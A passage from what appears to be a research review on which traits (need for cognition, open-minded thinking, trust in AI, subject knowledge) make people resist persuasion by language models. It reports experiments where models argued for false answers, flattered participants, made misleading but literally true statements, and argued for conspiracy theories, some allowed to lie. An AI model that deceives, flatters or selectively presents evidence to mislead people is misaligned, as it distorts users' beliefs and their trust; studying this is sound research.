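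Reflective people may also be better at noticing small changes in their own views. To report a change, a person has to remember what they thought before and compare it with what they think now, and people who enjoy thinking are more likely to make the effort. Two participants might both move three points on climate policy, but one might report a change of 30 and the other none. To test this, researchers could ask participants for their opinion before and after each conversation, also ask how much they think it changed, and see whether high scorers report more change for the same amount of movement.

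The difference, if real, could come from the topics of the conversations. When an adviser defends a wrong answer about physics or probability, a student who thinks hard enough has a chance of finding the mistake. Many questions about climate change and maths anxiety have no single right answer, and thinking hard about them may turn up good points on several sides. In Talk2AI, a hidden request also had the language models look for faults in the participant's reasoning. If those faults were real, the elaboration likelihood model predicts that a thoughtful person would accept the criticism more readily than a careless one. But the language models' reasoning had faults too, since an automatic classifier found fallacies in 14.5% of their messages and 17% of the participants'.

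Short scales are a weaker explanation. In Talk2AI, the four statements about seeking out hard problems had a reliability of 0.86, and the other two had 0.68. Imprecision of this size would shrink a real effect by about 8% and 17%, respectively, but wouldn't reverse its direction.

However, the wording of the questionnaire could reverse the association between need for cognition and persuasion, because some people tend to agree with any statement they are given. In the questionnaire that Jones and colleagues used, the statements describe a dislike of hard thinking, so these people would get low scores for need for cognition. They might also agree easily with an adviser. In Talk2AI, four of the six statements describe a liking for hard thinking, so the same people would tend to get high scores. They might also choose a high number when asked how much their opinion had changed. A habit of agreeing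 could therefore produce both results even if need for cognition had no effect.

This is unlikely to fully explain the students' results, because the same habit should have shown up about as clearly on other subscales. It is a more plausible explanation for Talk2AI, where the two statements worded in the opposite direction formed a separate factor. Carrillo and colleagues interpret that factor as mental persistence, but it may partly reflect the direction of the wording.

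Dropout is another problem for Talk2AI. Of the 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations and 770 (29%) were in the final sample. People who found the chatbot irritating or unconvincing could drop out during the three weeks. Those with a low need for cognition had an extra reason to leave, since the study required a lot of thinking and writing, so the ones who stayed may not be typical of low scorers.

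The experiments by Jones and colleagues are therefore better evidence about resistance, even though their estimate is small and comes from students answering factual puzzles. Talk2AI is better evidence about who feels influenced. A stronger test would measure need for cognition several days beforehand, using statements worded in both directions, then randomly assign people to a model that makes strong arguments, a model that makes weak ones, or a neutral conversation.

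### Whether conversation makes people think harder

If thinking about good arguments makes them more persuasive, a language model should be more persuasive when it draws people into a discussion. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025) tested this idea in two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on political and social topics in schools with 1,819. In both experiments, which ran in May 2024, GPT-4 argued against opinions that participants already held. Some participants read a single general message, and others read a message tailored to their background and views. Two more groups had six-turn conversations in which the model either made arguments directly or used motivational interviewing, a therapy technique of asking questions that help people find their own reasons to change. The control groups read or chatted about board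 games.

Opinions generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and conversation did no better than the single general message. Motivational interviewing was often the least effective approach and had no significant effect on opinions about immigration. The experiments could reliably detect differences of about 2 points, so any advantage of conversation was probably small. Argyle and colleagues also compared summaries of the model's arguments and found similar content in every condition, so worse arguments are unlikely to explain why conversation did no better.

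Argyle and colleagues suggest that established theories of elaboration may need to be revised or even replaced, although they warn against reading too much into two experiments. The results are strong evidence against the idea that a short discussion automatically makes a message more persuasive. They are weaker evidence against the elaboration likelihood model, under which more thinking should help strong arguments and harm weak ones. If people found GPT-4's arguments middling, extra thinking could have produced about as many objections as favourable thoughts. Testing the model properly would have required varying the strength of the arguments as well as the amount of interaction.

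The conversations may not have made people think harder. Paid participants with nothing else on the screen may have read the single message carefully, and the conversations lasted a few minutes at most. Jones and colleagues also found no link between the number of messages in a conversation and the adviser's success. Replying to a chatbot takes some effort, but that effort can go into typing instead of examining the arguments.

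In the later British experiments, GPT-4o did persuade people more in conversation than with a single message. But the conversations also let the model present more information, so deeper thinking isn't the only possible reason. Neither set of experiments shows whether conversation helps more with people who enjoy thinking. The theory's prediction about persistence also remains open for conversations like those in Argyle and colleagues' study, which measured opinions only immediately afterwards.

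### When a model makes weak arguments look strong

Need for cognition should help people notice when an impressive-looking argument is weak. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn from experience that strong messages tend to be long and detailed, and then treat length as a sign of strength. Language models can easily produce long, detailed messages. In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, the typical message from GPT-5 had 237 characters, compared with 56 for a human adviser. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (2024) cites research in which people perceived structured, detailed answers from language models as more truthful.

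Flattery is another cue that requires little thought. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the adviser's odds of success were about 2.5 times as high when its first message complimented the participant's intelligence or reasoning, even after controlling for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers didn't randomly assign flattery, so it may not have caused the difference. Under the elaboration likelihood model, length and compliments should work best on people with a low need for cognition, but Jones and colleagues did not report whether they did.

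Anyone willing to do the work can find some of the flaws in a model's arguments. One question in these experiments was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than a real one. The model sometimes gave the height of Mount Everest on a ball 57 millimetres across as about 0.15 millimetres. Everest is about 8.8 kilometres high and the Earth is about 12,700 kilometres across, so the correct height is 57 × 8.8/12,700, or about 0.04 millimetres. A person who enjoys this kind of problem might check the figure, but most people would not.

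Readers can't find other flaws by thinking alone. Suppose a model invents a study of 40,000 patients in which a vitamin halved the risk of a disease. A reader with a low need for cognition may skip the details and remain unmoved, while one with a high need for cognition may consider the study's size, see that the conclusion follows from the result, and become more convinced. In the theory's terms, this is a strong argument because it prompts favourable thoughts in people who examine it. Only someone who already knows the research or looks it up can tell that the study doesn't exist. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites work by Danry and colleagues in which explanations designed to mislead could persuade people more than accurate ones.

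Misleading statements that are literally true may be even harder to catch. When arguing for a false answer, GPT-5 made such statements in 84% of conversations, compared with 66% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. Across the experiments, an adviser that made them had about 50% higher odds of success. Two researchers independently read 140 transcripts to identify tactics of this kind and agreed less about misleading statements than about any other category (κ = 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers were looking for these tactics and could reread every line, whereas participants had at most five minutes and also had to write a reply.

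## Actively open-minded thinking: protection or exposure

Actively open-minded thinkers look for evidence against their own views and weigh it fairly. This should make them harder to fool, and on average they hold fewer false beliefs. But when a language model argued against conspiracy theories, believers who scored high on this trait changed their minds more than other believers did. This was probably good for them, since the theories were mostly false. A model arguing for a falsehood might also persuade them more than it persuades other people, but the experiments that could have tested this didn't measure the trait.

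### Baron's concept

The psychologist Jonathan Baron named actively open-minded thinking in the 1980s. In his account, thinking means searching for possibilities and evidence, then drawing conclusions from them. People often search too little, look mainly for support for the answer they favour, and end up more certain than their search justifies. An actively open-minded thinker tries to correct these habits. For example, if they suspected that a new medicine was causing their headaches, they would ask how often they had headaches before taking it, and would become less suspicious if the headaches had been just as frequent.

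Actively open-minded thinking is related to need for cognition but more specific. *The impact of actively open-minded thinking on social media communication* (Carpenter, Preotiuc-Pietro and colleagues, 2018) describes it as a preference for varied information, including information that may conflict with one's first intuition.

Actively open-minded thinking also differs from openness to experience, a broad personality trait that covers imagination, curiosity, and a taste for art and novelty. A person can be high in either one and low in the other. For example, someone who loves experimental theatre may never question their political views.

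Open-mindedness is also different from agreeing easily, which means going along with good and bad arguments alike. Baron's ideal thinker is fair to every possibility, including the one they already believe, so a poor argument against that belief should hardly move them.

### How researchers measure it

Keith Stanovich and Richard West published the first widely used scale in 1997. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, explain that it covered reflecting instead of acting on impulse, wanting good reasons for one's actions, tolerating ambiguity, and seeking out information that contradicts one's beliefs. The scale had grown to 41 statements by 2007, and Stanovich and Toplak now use a version with 13.

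*When Truth Misleads* (2026), a study of correcting misinformation, uses a short version of the actively open-minded thinking scale, in which people rate their agreement with six statements from 1 to 5. The score rises when they agree that people should take account of evidence against their beliefs and should always consider new possibilities. Agreeing with any of the other four statements lowers it, including that changing your mind is a sign of weakness and that intuition is the best guide to decisions. Someone who strongly agrees with all six averages only 2.3, so a tendency to agree with every statement doesn't produce a high score.

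Stanovich and Toplak question some of the scale's wording. Religious people may think a statement about holding on to "beliefs" refers to their faith, and statements with this word inflate the scale's correlations with religiosity and political ideology. Even without the word, liberals score higher than conservatives, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.40.

The scale could therefore just be measuring liberal politics. To check, Stanovich and Toplak also measured left-wing authoritarianism. Liberals scored higher on it (r = 0.29 to 0.32), so if the scale measured only liberalism, people who scored high on the scale should have too. They scored lower (r = −0.20), which is good evidence that the scale also measures something else.

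A harder problem is that people are describing themselves, and most know they are supposed to consider the other side even if they don't always do it. High scorers may also be more intelligent on average, which could explain some of their better judgement. Stanovich and Toplak plan to test whether the trait has benefits beyond those of intelligence, according to *Actively open-minded thinking protects against political extremism better than liberal ideology* (Dolan, 2026).

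### The case for protection

People who score high on actively open-minded thinking are less superstitious. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* reports correlations from −0.38 to −0.59 between superstition and the more recent versions of the scale, and also links the trait to lower belief in conspiracy theories. But people who reject every unusual claim would also score low on superstition and conspiracy belief, so a fair test has to include some unusual claims that are true.

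Stanovich and Toplak ran such a test with 682 American adults. Participants rated well-known conspiracy theories that people have had years to investigate. Some were false, such as the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job, and others described real plots.

Participants who suspected that hidden forces control events believed more of both the false and the true theories, while those who readily trusted the government believed fewer of both. These attitudes affect how readily people believe in any plot, but don't make them better at telling which plots are real. Actively open-minded thinking was the only measure in the study associated with believing fewer of the false theories and slightly more of the true ones, although the result for true theories was not significant.

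Actively open-minded thinking correlated at 0.36 with the ability to tell true theories from false ones, compared with 0.21 for liberal ideology. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.36 means that about 62% of people with above-average open-mindedness would also be above average at telling the theories apart. That is a useful improvement on the 50% expected by chance, but many open-minded people would still do poorly.

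Stanovich and Toplak also tested claims they expected liberals to find tempting, including that Donald Trump's campaign had staged the July 2024 attempt to assassinate him. Liberals were more likely to believe this (r = 0.34), while open-minded participants were less likely to (r = −0.15), even though the two groups overlap. This is some evidence that open-minded people resist falsehoods that suit their own side.

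Other claims are weaker evidence. One was that because of how the founders of the United States set things up, only white people can be truly free and successful. The researchers consider this too sweeping, but whether to agree depends partly on how a reader interprets it. The trait made no significant difference here (r = −0.07). Dolan notes that testing conservatives' blind spots would require a different set of claims.

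Open-minded people also seem to judge other people slightly more accurately. Carpenter and colleagues had 943 people guess from 20 tweets whether each author was a Republican or a Democrat, and the participants were right 82% of the time. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of actively open-minded thinking multiplied the odds of a correct guess by 1.24, enough to raise accuracy from 82% to about 85%. For guesses about an author's gender, each extra point raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. High scorers may have done better because they paid more attention to a dull task.

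All of these results are correlations. To test whether open-minded thinking itself helps, researchers have to encourage it in some people and not in others. PsyPost's *a simple cognitive vaccine can make you more resistant to misinformation* describes two studies in which Biddlestone and colleagues did this with a short message. In the second study, people who read the message were better at spotting fake news and better overall at telling real information from false, which is the stronger sign of discernment. The message had a smaller direct effect on belief in conspiracy theories.

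The evidence that actively open-minded thinking protects people is fairly good in studies of the beliefs they hold and how they judge headlines. It is weaker for conversations, because participants in these studies did not face a persuader who could answer their objections. An open-minded person might hold few false beliefs partly because nobody has yet argued skilfully for one.

### Why debunking works

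If DebunkBot works because of the evidence it presents, it should work best on people who are willing to revise their beliefs in light of evidence. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested whether evidence is what makes it effective, in two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. In the first experiment, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

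| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| The model informed participants without trying to persuade them | 11.6 |
| The model kept its replies short, about half the usual length | 13.8 |
| The researchers presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew that the model would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The model tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

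Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, so some of the other changes may have mattered a little.

The second experiment used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and included a control group that discussed an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full debunking conversation, 11.8 after a single message written for the participant, and 1.4 in the control group. The small drop in the control group suggests that some of the 3.8 points in the first experiment did not come from persuasion.

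Without evidence to draw on, the model told more stories and asked participants to think of the people affected by the events. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Removing the facts also removed sources and precise detail, so the researchers use "facts" to mean all of these features together and have not yet separated their effects. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that believers were responding mainly to friendliness or to the novelty of a chatbot.

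### Open-minded believers changed their minds more

Neither of these experiments measured actively open-minded thinking. Costello and colleagues instead used data from the first of the 2024 DebunkBot experiments, whose participants had responded to six statements about such thinking in a follow-up survey. The abstract of the 2025 preprint of *Just the facts* lists the result among the new findings, so readers could easily think it came from the new participants.

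The analysis covered 623 people, 365 of whom had discussed their conspiracy theory with the model. It gives this relationship between the trait and the treatment effect:

fall in belief due to debunking = 16.0 + 3.7 × open-mindedness

Debunking lowered belief by about 12.3 points among people one standard deviation below average in open-mindedness and by about 19.8 points among people one standard deviation above. The reduction grew by about 3.75 points for each standard deviation of open-mindedness (95% CI 1.0 to 6.5, p = .009). In the control group, open-mindedness made almost no difference to how much belief changed.

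On this evidence, open-minded believers are less resistant to persuasion than other believers. Because the theories were mostly false, changing their views more usually brought them closer to the truth. The evidence doesn't show whether the same openness would make them easier for a model to mislead.

The main weakness of the result is that participants answered the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation. Someone whom a chatbot has talked out of a long-held belief may start to see themselves as open-minded. The researchers point out that average scores were nearly the same in the treatment group (4.13) and the control group (4.08), and that about 78% of each group completed the follow-up. This makes the problem less likely but doesn't rule it out. People who changed their minds may have come to see themselves as more open-minded and people who held firm as less so, leaving the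 average unchanged. If so, scores should be more spread out in the treatment group than in the control group, which would be easy to check.

Another measure avoids the timing problem. In the second experiment in *Just the Facts*, participants said before the conversation whether they had seriously considered that their belief might be wrong. Debunking lowered belief by 16.2 points among people one standard deviation above average on this question and by 10.7 among those one standard deviation below. The pattern fits the earlier result, but the difference was barely significant (p = .045) and was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = .31). People who had questioned their belief were also less sure of it to begin with, so the answers may partly reflect prior certainty.

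The wording of the six statements raises further doubts. The most typical one says that what you believe to be true matters more than evidence against your beliefs, the kind of language Stanovich and Toplak warn about. Religious or conservative participants may have scored lower because of the word "beliefs". But neither religiosity nor political orientation consistently changed the effect of debunking in the 2024 experiments, so these traits probably don't explain why open-minded people changed their views more.

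All six statements also describe closed-mindedness, so a person who agrees with everything would get the lowest possible score. If such people had easily agreed with the model, low scorers would have changed their beliefs more than high scorers, but they changed them less. Such people might, however, have kept agreeing with the conspiracy theory each time they rated it, which would make low scorers look resistant.

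The reported Bayes factor of 1.09 makes the result look weaker than it is. It means that the data are about equally likely whether or not the trait matters, but it depends on what size of effect the researchers considered plausible beforehand. They allowed for differences as large as 20 points or more per standard deviation. If they had expected differences of around 5 points, the Bayes factor would have been about 3, which is modest evidence that the trait matters. Still, the analysis was post hoc and rests on one experiment, so a replication could easily find a smaller difference.

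Here the more open-minded believers were easier to persuade. If the difference is real, it contradicts the expectation that careful thinkers who believe a conspiracy theory will have elaborate reasons for it and resist debunking. These believers may not have come across good counterevidence until the model supplied it.

### Arguments for and against the same theories

Testing whether open-minded people are also easier to mislead requires a model that sometimes argues for a falsehood. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 2,724 participants in all. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. The researchers kept those whose rating was between 25 and 75 out of 100, then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue either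 for the theory or against it. Starting near the middle left participants about as much room to move up as down, which debunking studies often fail to do.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o had no safeguards and was allowed to lie. Belief rose by 13.7 points on average when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The difference between these effects could easily be due to chance, so arguing for the truth was not reliably more persuasive. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects, raising belief by about 12 points and lowering it by about 13.

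In the first experiment, belief shifted by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory but only 8% of those who heard the case for it, a difference the averages don't show. False arguments more often persuaded people that a theory might have some truth to it, while true ones more often led them to abandon it. But participants rated the model's arguments for conspiracies as slightly stronger (4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8) and the two versions as about equally biased.

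Many of the misleading model's claims were accurate. An automated fact-checker scored its claims at 70 out of 100 for accuracy on average, compared with 79 when the model was debunking. Belief rose by about 13 points even in the quarter of misleading conversations with the most accurate claims. A model can build a false case by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so a participant who checked each fact would find few errors.

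Costello and colleagues reported no measure of actively open-minded thinking, so these experiments can't show whether open-minded people were more or less vulnerable to the misleading model. They did test other moderators, including trust in AI, political ideology and general belief in conspiracies.

Among people who believed many conspiracy theories, debunking was weaker relative to arguments in favour. Open-minded people tend to believe fewer such theories, so they may respond relatively well to debunking. This is only weak evidence about open-mindedness, because people who already believe many conspiracy theories have other reasons to find another one plausible.

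Being easy to persuade can also help people recover from being misled. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy then learned that the model had misled them and talked with another model that corrected the first one's claims. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy fell by about 18 points, to roughly 6 points below where it had started. But these participants received the correction immediately, while most people misled by a chatbot would have to find one themselves.

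Experiments may understate how much open-mindedness protects people. Perhaps the best argument for this is that Baron's ideal thinker looks for the other side, but participants in a short online study have little chance to do so. Outside the laboratory, a one-sided conversation might briefly convince an open-minded person, who would then look up the counterarguments. Someone less open-minded might be harder to convince but never check the claim after accepting it.

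### Updating and discounting

An invented example shows why a willingness to change one's mind isn't enough. Suppose that random searches of an archive turn up a suspicious-looking document 60% of the time if there was a cover-up and 20% of the time if there wasn't. Finding one is three times as likely if there was a cover-up, so someone who starts at 50% goes from even odds to 3 to 1, or a 75% probability of a cover-up.

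Now suppose a persuader reads five documents and shows the reader only the most suspicious one. The chance of finding at least one that looks suspicious is 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%, if there was a cover-up, and 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, if there wasn't. The likelihood ratio is only about 1.5, which justifies raising the probability of a cover-up from 50% to 60%. The reader sees the same document as before, but it is weaker evidence because of how the persuader chose it.

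The table shows how three people might respond. A full updater takes the document at face value, a half updater changes their belief half as much, and a discounter takes into account how the persuader chose the document.

| Person, starting at 50% | Document found at random | Document picked by a persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Full updater | 75% | 75% |
| Half updater | 63% | 63% |
| Discounter | 75% | 60% |

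The half updater looks more resistant than the full updater, but it also responds too little to honest evidence. Only the discounter responds differently to the two documents. If the persuader had invented the document, the full updater would still end at 75% and the half updater at 63%. The discounter would end at 60% if it treated the document as one-sided, and would stay at 50% only if it realised the document was fake.

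Readers have more reason to discount a suspicious document when the persuader picked it from a larger archive. A persuader who can search 20 documents will almost certainly find a suspicious one whether or not there was a cover-up, so finding one is almost no evidence of a cover-up. A language model can draw on a vast number of facts about any famous event, so when it is instructed to argue for one side, a few suggestive facts are weak evidence that its side is right.

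People can discount evidence in this way only if they realise that someone selected it. The participants who thought the two versions of GPT-4o were equally biased apparently did not realise this. Knowing that a model is meant to persuade them may not be enough. In *Just the Facts*, telling people this beforehand made no clear difference, although the model's evidence was mostly good, which gave them less reason to discount it.

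Willingness to update is separate from skill at discounting selective evidence. The scales measure whether people think they should consider contrary evidence and change their minds. They don't measure whether people consider how the evidence was chosen, so someone could score high whether they take selective evidence at face value or discount it. The willingness and the skill may often go together, since open-minded people are better than average at telling true conspiracies from false ones. But they may do this by using what they already know, which would help little against a model that presents facts they have never heard.

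### An experiment to separate the two

Researchers could measure both willingness to change one's mind and the ability to discount selectively chosen evidence, then test whether they predict responses to honest and misleading persuasion. Several days before any conversation, participants would complete a scale of actively open-minded thinking, with statements worded in both directions and without the word "belief". They would also do a short task based on the archive example. In some rounds a computer would pick a document at random, and in others an advocate would pick the most suspicious of five. A participant who updates by 25 points on the random document and 10 on the advocate's discounts well, while one who updates by 25 points on both is willing to change their mind but does not discount.

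Participants would then discuss a claim they were unsure about. The researchers would know whether the claim was true, and would randomly assign the model to argue for the right answer with a fair selection of evidence or for the wrong answer with a misleading selection. Each version would need a control group that discussed something unrelated.

If actively open-minded thinking is only a willingness to update, high scorers should move further than low scorers toward both true and false conclusions. If it also includes the skill of discounting, high scorers should move further only toward true conclusions. In either case, people who do better on the archive task should move less toward false conclusions, even among equally open-minded people.

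The experiment would need about 2,000 people to reliably detect a difference if each standard deviation of open-mindedness added 3.7 points to movement toward the truth, as it did with DebunkBot, and nothing to movement toward the falsehood. This assumes that participants' initial ratings predict their final ones well. A difference half as large would require about 8,000 people. The experiments in which models argued both sides had 2,724 participants, so adding a six-statement questionnaire to them could have provided at least a rough answer.

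Researchers can't randomly assign people to be open-minded, but they can randomly assign some to read a message like the one Biddlestone and colleagues used. If the message made people quicker to accept true arguments but not false ones, it would be safe to recommend. If it made them quicker to accept both, they would also need to learn to recognise one-sided evidence.

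## Trust in AI, knowledge and personality

People may also resist a language model because of distrust in AI, knowledge of the subject, or general personality. The evidence is strongest for trust in AI, although a large preregistered test found no clear effect. The evidence for knowledge is weaker. Knowing the subject probably helps people keep correct beliefs, but people's own ratings of how much they know have not predicted resistance. The evidence is weakest for broad personality traits, because the two main studies disagree.

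### Trust in AI

In the 2024 DebunkBot experiments, Costello and colleagues found that debunking had less effect on people who distrusted AI. Trust in institutions also made a difference, so distrust of AI may partly reflect a wider distrust of official information.

Trust was also the strongest predictor of reported opinion change in Talk2AI, the four-week Italian study. Carrillo and colleagues measured it with eight questions about how much people trusted, relied on and felt comfortable with language models. But participants answered these questions before each weekly conversation, so someone who found the first conversation convincing may have reported more trust before the second. People who trusted language models also rated the chatbot as more human, so they may tend to give a chatbot high ratings on most things, including how much it changed their mind.

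Aldahoul and colleagues planned in advance to test trust and four other characteristics in their experiment on policy proposals. Participants answered the questions about trust before any conversation. The table shows the factor by which the model's effect, an odds ratio, is multiplied for each standard deviation increase in a characteristic. A number above 1 means people with more of the characteristic were easier to persuade. In "steered" conversations, the model had instructions to argue for one side.

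| Characteristic | All conversations (95% confidence interval) | Steered conversations only (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in language models | 1.04 (0.90 to 1.20) | 1.20 (0.93 to 1.55) |
| Familiarity with language models | 0.99 (0.83 to 1.18) | 0.94 (0.69 to 1.27) |
| Belief that language models are neutral | 0.96 (0.83 to 1.11) | 1.26 (0.98 to 1.63) |
| Interest in politics | 1.04 (0.89 to 1.21) | 0.76 (0.58 to 1.00) |
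| Breadth of news consumption | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) | 0.89 (0.69 to 1.15) |

None of the five was significant after correction for multiple tests. Every estimate in the first column is close to 1, but this is weak evidence that they don't matter. Most of the conversations with a model that leaned one way were unsteered, and conversations that don't persuade people on average can't show much about who resists.

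The steered conversations are more informative, but their results are much less precise. Someone otherwise equally likely to support or oppose a proposal would be about 29 percentage points more likely to choose the conservative side after talking with a conservative-steered model than after talking with a liberal-steered one. At the central estimate, this gap would be 33 points for someone one standard deviation above average in trust and 25 points for someone one standard deviation below. The confidence interval runs from gaps of 39 and 19 points, respectively, to gaps of 27 and 31, so the experiment is consistent with trust mattering a great deal or not at all.

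DiGiuseppe and Robison found that warning people about a model's partisan bias made it less persuasive, which suggests that people who believe language models are neutral are easier to persuade. This is better evidence than the estimate of 1.26 in the table, which is in the same direction but could be due to chance.

Differences in design could explain why trust seemed to matter in the DebunkBot experiments but not in Aldahoul and colleagues' study. The DebunkBot experiments had more participants (about 2,000 compared with 1,523) and used a 100-point scale, which makes it easier to see whose views changed less. Aldahoul and colleagues recorded only support or opposition. They also kept 391 chats in which the participant waited for the timer to run out without writing anything. Keeping these chats is a sensible way to estimate the effect of offering a conversation, but it makes differences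 between people harder to detect.

The situations also differed. DebunkBot openly contradicted a belief that participants held, so they had to decide whether to trust the chatbot or themselves. Participants in the policy experiment didn't know that the model favored one side, and some probably had no firm opinion for it to contradict. Trust may matter most when people notice that a source disagrees with them.

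Trust also depends on experience with a particular adviser. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. GPT-5 persuaded them in 90% of final conversations if it had argued for the right answer in all four earlier ones, and in 55% if it had done so in only two. The researchers randomly assigned this track record, so the result is good evidence that a history of correct advice makes a model more persuasive. Human advisers gained little from a perfect record (51% compared with 45%), perhaps because they couldn't explain even the right answers well.

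This kind of trust lowers resistance without improving discernment. In the first experiment, some advisers argued for a wrong answer in the final conversation. Those with a perfect record persuaded 23 out of 24 people, while those that had been right half the time persuaded 15 out of 21. Trusting an adviser that has been right before is reasonable, but it makes people more likely to believe the adviser when it is wrong.

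### Trusting a chatbot's ability and feeling comfortable with it

Different kinds of trust may have different effects. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) distinguished competent trust, confidence in an assistant's ability, from emotional trust, feeling secure about relying on it. Their 407 British participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They answered both questions again after talking with an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks.

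The assistant was persuasive. Between 54% and 60% of the people who initially approved the budget rejected it after the conversation, depending on the assistant's style, while only 9.5% of those who initially rejected it then approved it. The study had no group without an assistant, so some of these people might have changed their minds anyway, but random switching would not easily explain why switching to rejection was so much more common.

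People with more competent trust lost more confidence in the experts (β = 0.20, or a fifth of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of trust), while people with more emotional trust lost less (β = −0.20). The two kinds of trust correlated at about 0.77, so most people who were high in one were high in the other. Their opposite effects therefore largely cancelled out, and trust in general made almost no difference to how far people's confidence fell. This overlap also makes the separate effects hard to estimate reliably.

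Trust in the assistant's competence also predicted rejecting the budget, while emotional trust did not. But Yazan and colleagues measured both kinds of trust after the conversation, so people may have rated the assistant competent because they had just accepted its arguments. The study gives good reason to ask separately about the assistant's ability and people's comfort with it, but it is weak evidence that either kind of trust makes people easier to persuade.

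### Whether it matters that the source is an AI

*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argued back less and moved further toward the other side's position when they thought they were talking to an AI rather than a person. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others believed they were talking to another participant. In both cases a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial opinion, so only the label differed. If distrust of AI protected people, those who thought they were talking to one should have resisted more.

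The proposed link is counterarguing, which people do partly to defend their own view and partly to change the other person's mind. In Tomaino's pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that it couldn't genuinely hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. People who see no point in trying to convince a chatbot have less reason to think of objections that could protect them from being persuaded.

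The researchers chose the label, so it must have caused the difference in persuasion. This doesn't prove that the missing objections were the reason, since people may argue less when they find an argument convincing. A direct test would ask a random subset of participants to object to each of the model's claims and check whether the label still made a difference.

Other experiments fit this explanation fairly well, because resistance in them was more closely linked to arguing back than to distrust. Partisan warnings about ChatGPT made people argue more and change their views less. Believing that a model was Chinese lowered people's trust but did not affect how much they argued or how much their views changed.

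But giving up on the argument doesn't always make people yield. The DebunkBot participant who complained that they couldn't argue with a computer kept their belief. In McGuire's terms, someone who sees no point in replying may listen without objecting, which makes yielding more likely, or may stop listening, which makes reception less likely.

In an experiment by Boissin and colleagues with 955 participants, debunking worked about as well when people thought the model was human. The experiment could have reliably detected a difference of 3 or 4 points if half of the participants saw each label ("AI" or "human") and ratings varied about as much as in the earlier debunking experiments. The label is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on debunking.

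The difference in topics may explain why the label mattered for exercise but not for DebunkBot. Few facts can settle when someone should exercise, so a person's opinion may depend mainly on whether they bother to defend it. DebunkBot's effect depended mostly on specific evidence. Conspiracy believers also cared about their position, which gave them a reason to object whoever they thought was writing.

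Jones and colleagues provide a less direct comparison, because they never told participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI. Of the people who talked with GPT-5, 94% correctly guessed that it was an AI. The nine who thought it was human were persuaded more often than the rest (89% compared with 69%), but nine people are too few to support a conclusion. People who talked with a human adviser guessed no better than chance, and 53% believed the adviser was an AI. There was no clear difference in how often they were persuaded based on their guess (51% for one guess and 47% for the other).

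These results make it doubtful that chatbots persuade people by seeming human. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that a human manner could make a chatbot seem warmer and more credible, and so make people less defensive. But people who treat it as a person may also start arguing with it out of habit. In the flood-barrier study, adding praise, greetings and emojis to a plain assistant reduced the drop in people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points. The plain version may have seemed more competent, or the praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade.

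### Knowledge of the subject

People who know a subject well should find it easier to spot false claims about it. The best evidence for this is indirect and comes from the experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which people who were confident and right resisted persuasion more. But students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic and probability were no harder to persuade.

Two features of these experiments make that result less surprising. The students rated their expertise after the conversations, when many had just learned that several of their answers were wrong. They may also have had little expertise. In the first experiment they scored between 30% and 67% on the questions. If all 123 students had guessed every answer, their scores would typically have ranged from about 27% to 73%. Scores in the second experiment ranged from 27% to 80%, so a few students may have known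 more, but most had little relevant knowledge to help them resist persuasion.

The result is therefore good evidence that calling yourself an expert doesn't protect you on hard questions, but weak evidence about whether real expertise does. A physicist and a student who enjoyed physics at school might both rate their knowledge as high, but only the physicist is likely to notice that a model has misapplied a law. Researchers could settle this by testing people's knowledge of the subject beforehand and recruiting some who work in the field.

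Interest in politics and breadth of news consumption are rough proxies for political knowledge. People more interested in politics seemed harder to persuade in steered conversations (0.76 in the table above) but easier to persuade in unsteered ones (1.23). Aldahoul and colleagues treat both results as noise because neither remained significant after correction. That seems right until another experiment replicates the first result. The political experiment gives little support to the common idea that only uninformed voters are persuadable.

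### Knowledge of AI

There is little sign so far that knowing about AI protects people from persuasion by helping them remember that a fluent answer can be wrong. Familiarity with language models made no clear difference to persuasion in the political experiment. In the flood-barrier study, AI literacy, measured by how familiar participants said they were with seven AI-related terms, did not predict how much confidence they lost in the experts. The loss was an estimated 2 points larger for each standard deviation of AI literacy, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 5. This makes strong protection unlikely, at least in that situation.

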